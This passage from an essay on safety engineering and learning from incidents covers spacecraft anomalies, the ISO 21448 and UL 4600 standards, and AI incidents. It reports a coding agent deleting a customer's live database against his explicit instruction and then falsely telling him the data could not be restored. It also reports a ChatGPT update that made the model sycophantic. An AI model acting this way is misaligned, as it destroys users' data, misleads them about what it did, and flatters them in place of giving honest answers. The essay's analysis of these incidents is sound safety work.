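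In a second study, *Empirical Analysis of Safety-Critical Anomalies During Operations*, Lutz and Mikulski classified nearly 200 anomalies from seven spacecraft. The anomalies often revealed unwritten requirements that the software had needed to meet all along. Both studies start from problems that occurred, so they can't show what share of the requirements was missing at launch, but they suggest that testing against the written requirements would have missed many of these problems.

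Two standards for automated vehicles make this kind of learning part of the safety work. ISO 21448, published in 2022, concerns hazards that arise without any fault, such as when a camera system works as designed but doesn't recognise an unusual vehicle. It divides driving scenarios into four groups by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers reduce the known hazardous scenarios by changing the design and testing it. They look for unknown ones through varied and realistic driving, and keep watching for them once the vehicles are on the road. Developers still need a stopping rule under the standard, because they have to choose how much remaining risk is acceptable.

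UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case and has developers attach measurements to the claims in it. A measurement that crosses its limit is evidence that a claim is false, even if nobody has been hurt. The company could test its claim that the approver reads every changed line by recording how long each approval takes. An approval of 900 changed lines in 20 seconds would disprove the claim, even if no password had leaked.

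AI developers have also changed their products and tests after incidents. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database, although the customer, Jason Lemkin, had told it to make no changes. The agent also told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said this should never have been possible. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones and started work on a mode that would let the agent plan without changing code. In hazard-analysis terms, the old protection relied on the agent obeying an instruction, while the new one limits what the agent can reach. Masad announced these design changes but no new test.

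OpenAI did add a test after an incident in April 2025, though it involved a chatbot rather than an agent. An update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT excessively flattering and agreeable, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company said that its checks before release had included no specific evaluation for this behaviour, known as sycophancy, and that it would add one. Researchers had been writing about sycophancy for years, so this was a known hazard without a test, like H4 in the coding agent's matrix. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had also felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update because its other tests and the reactions of users who had tried it looked good. A signed list of open doubts would have included the testers' unease, and somebody would have had to put their name to the decision to accept it.
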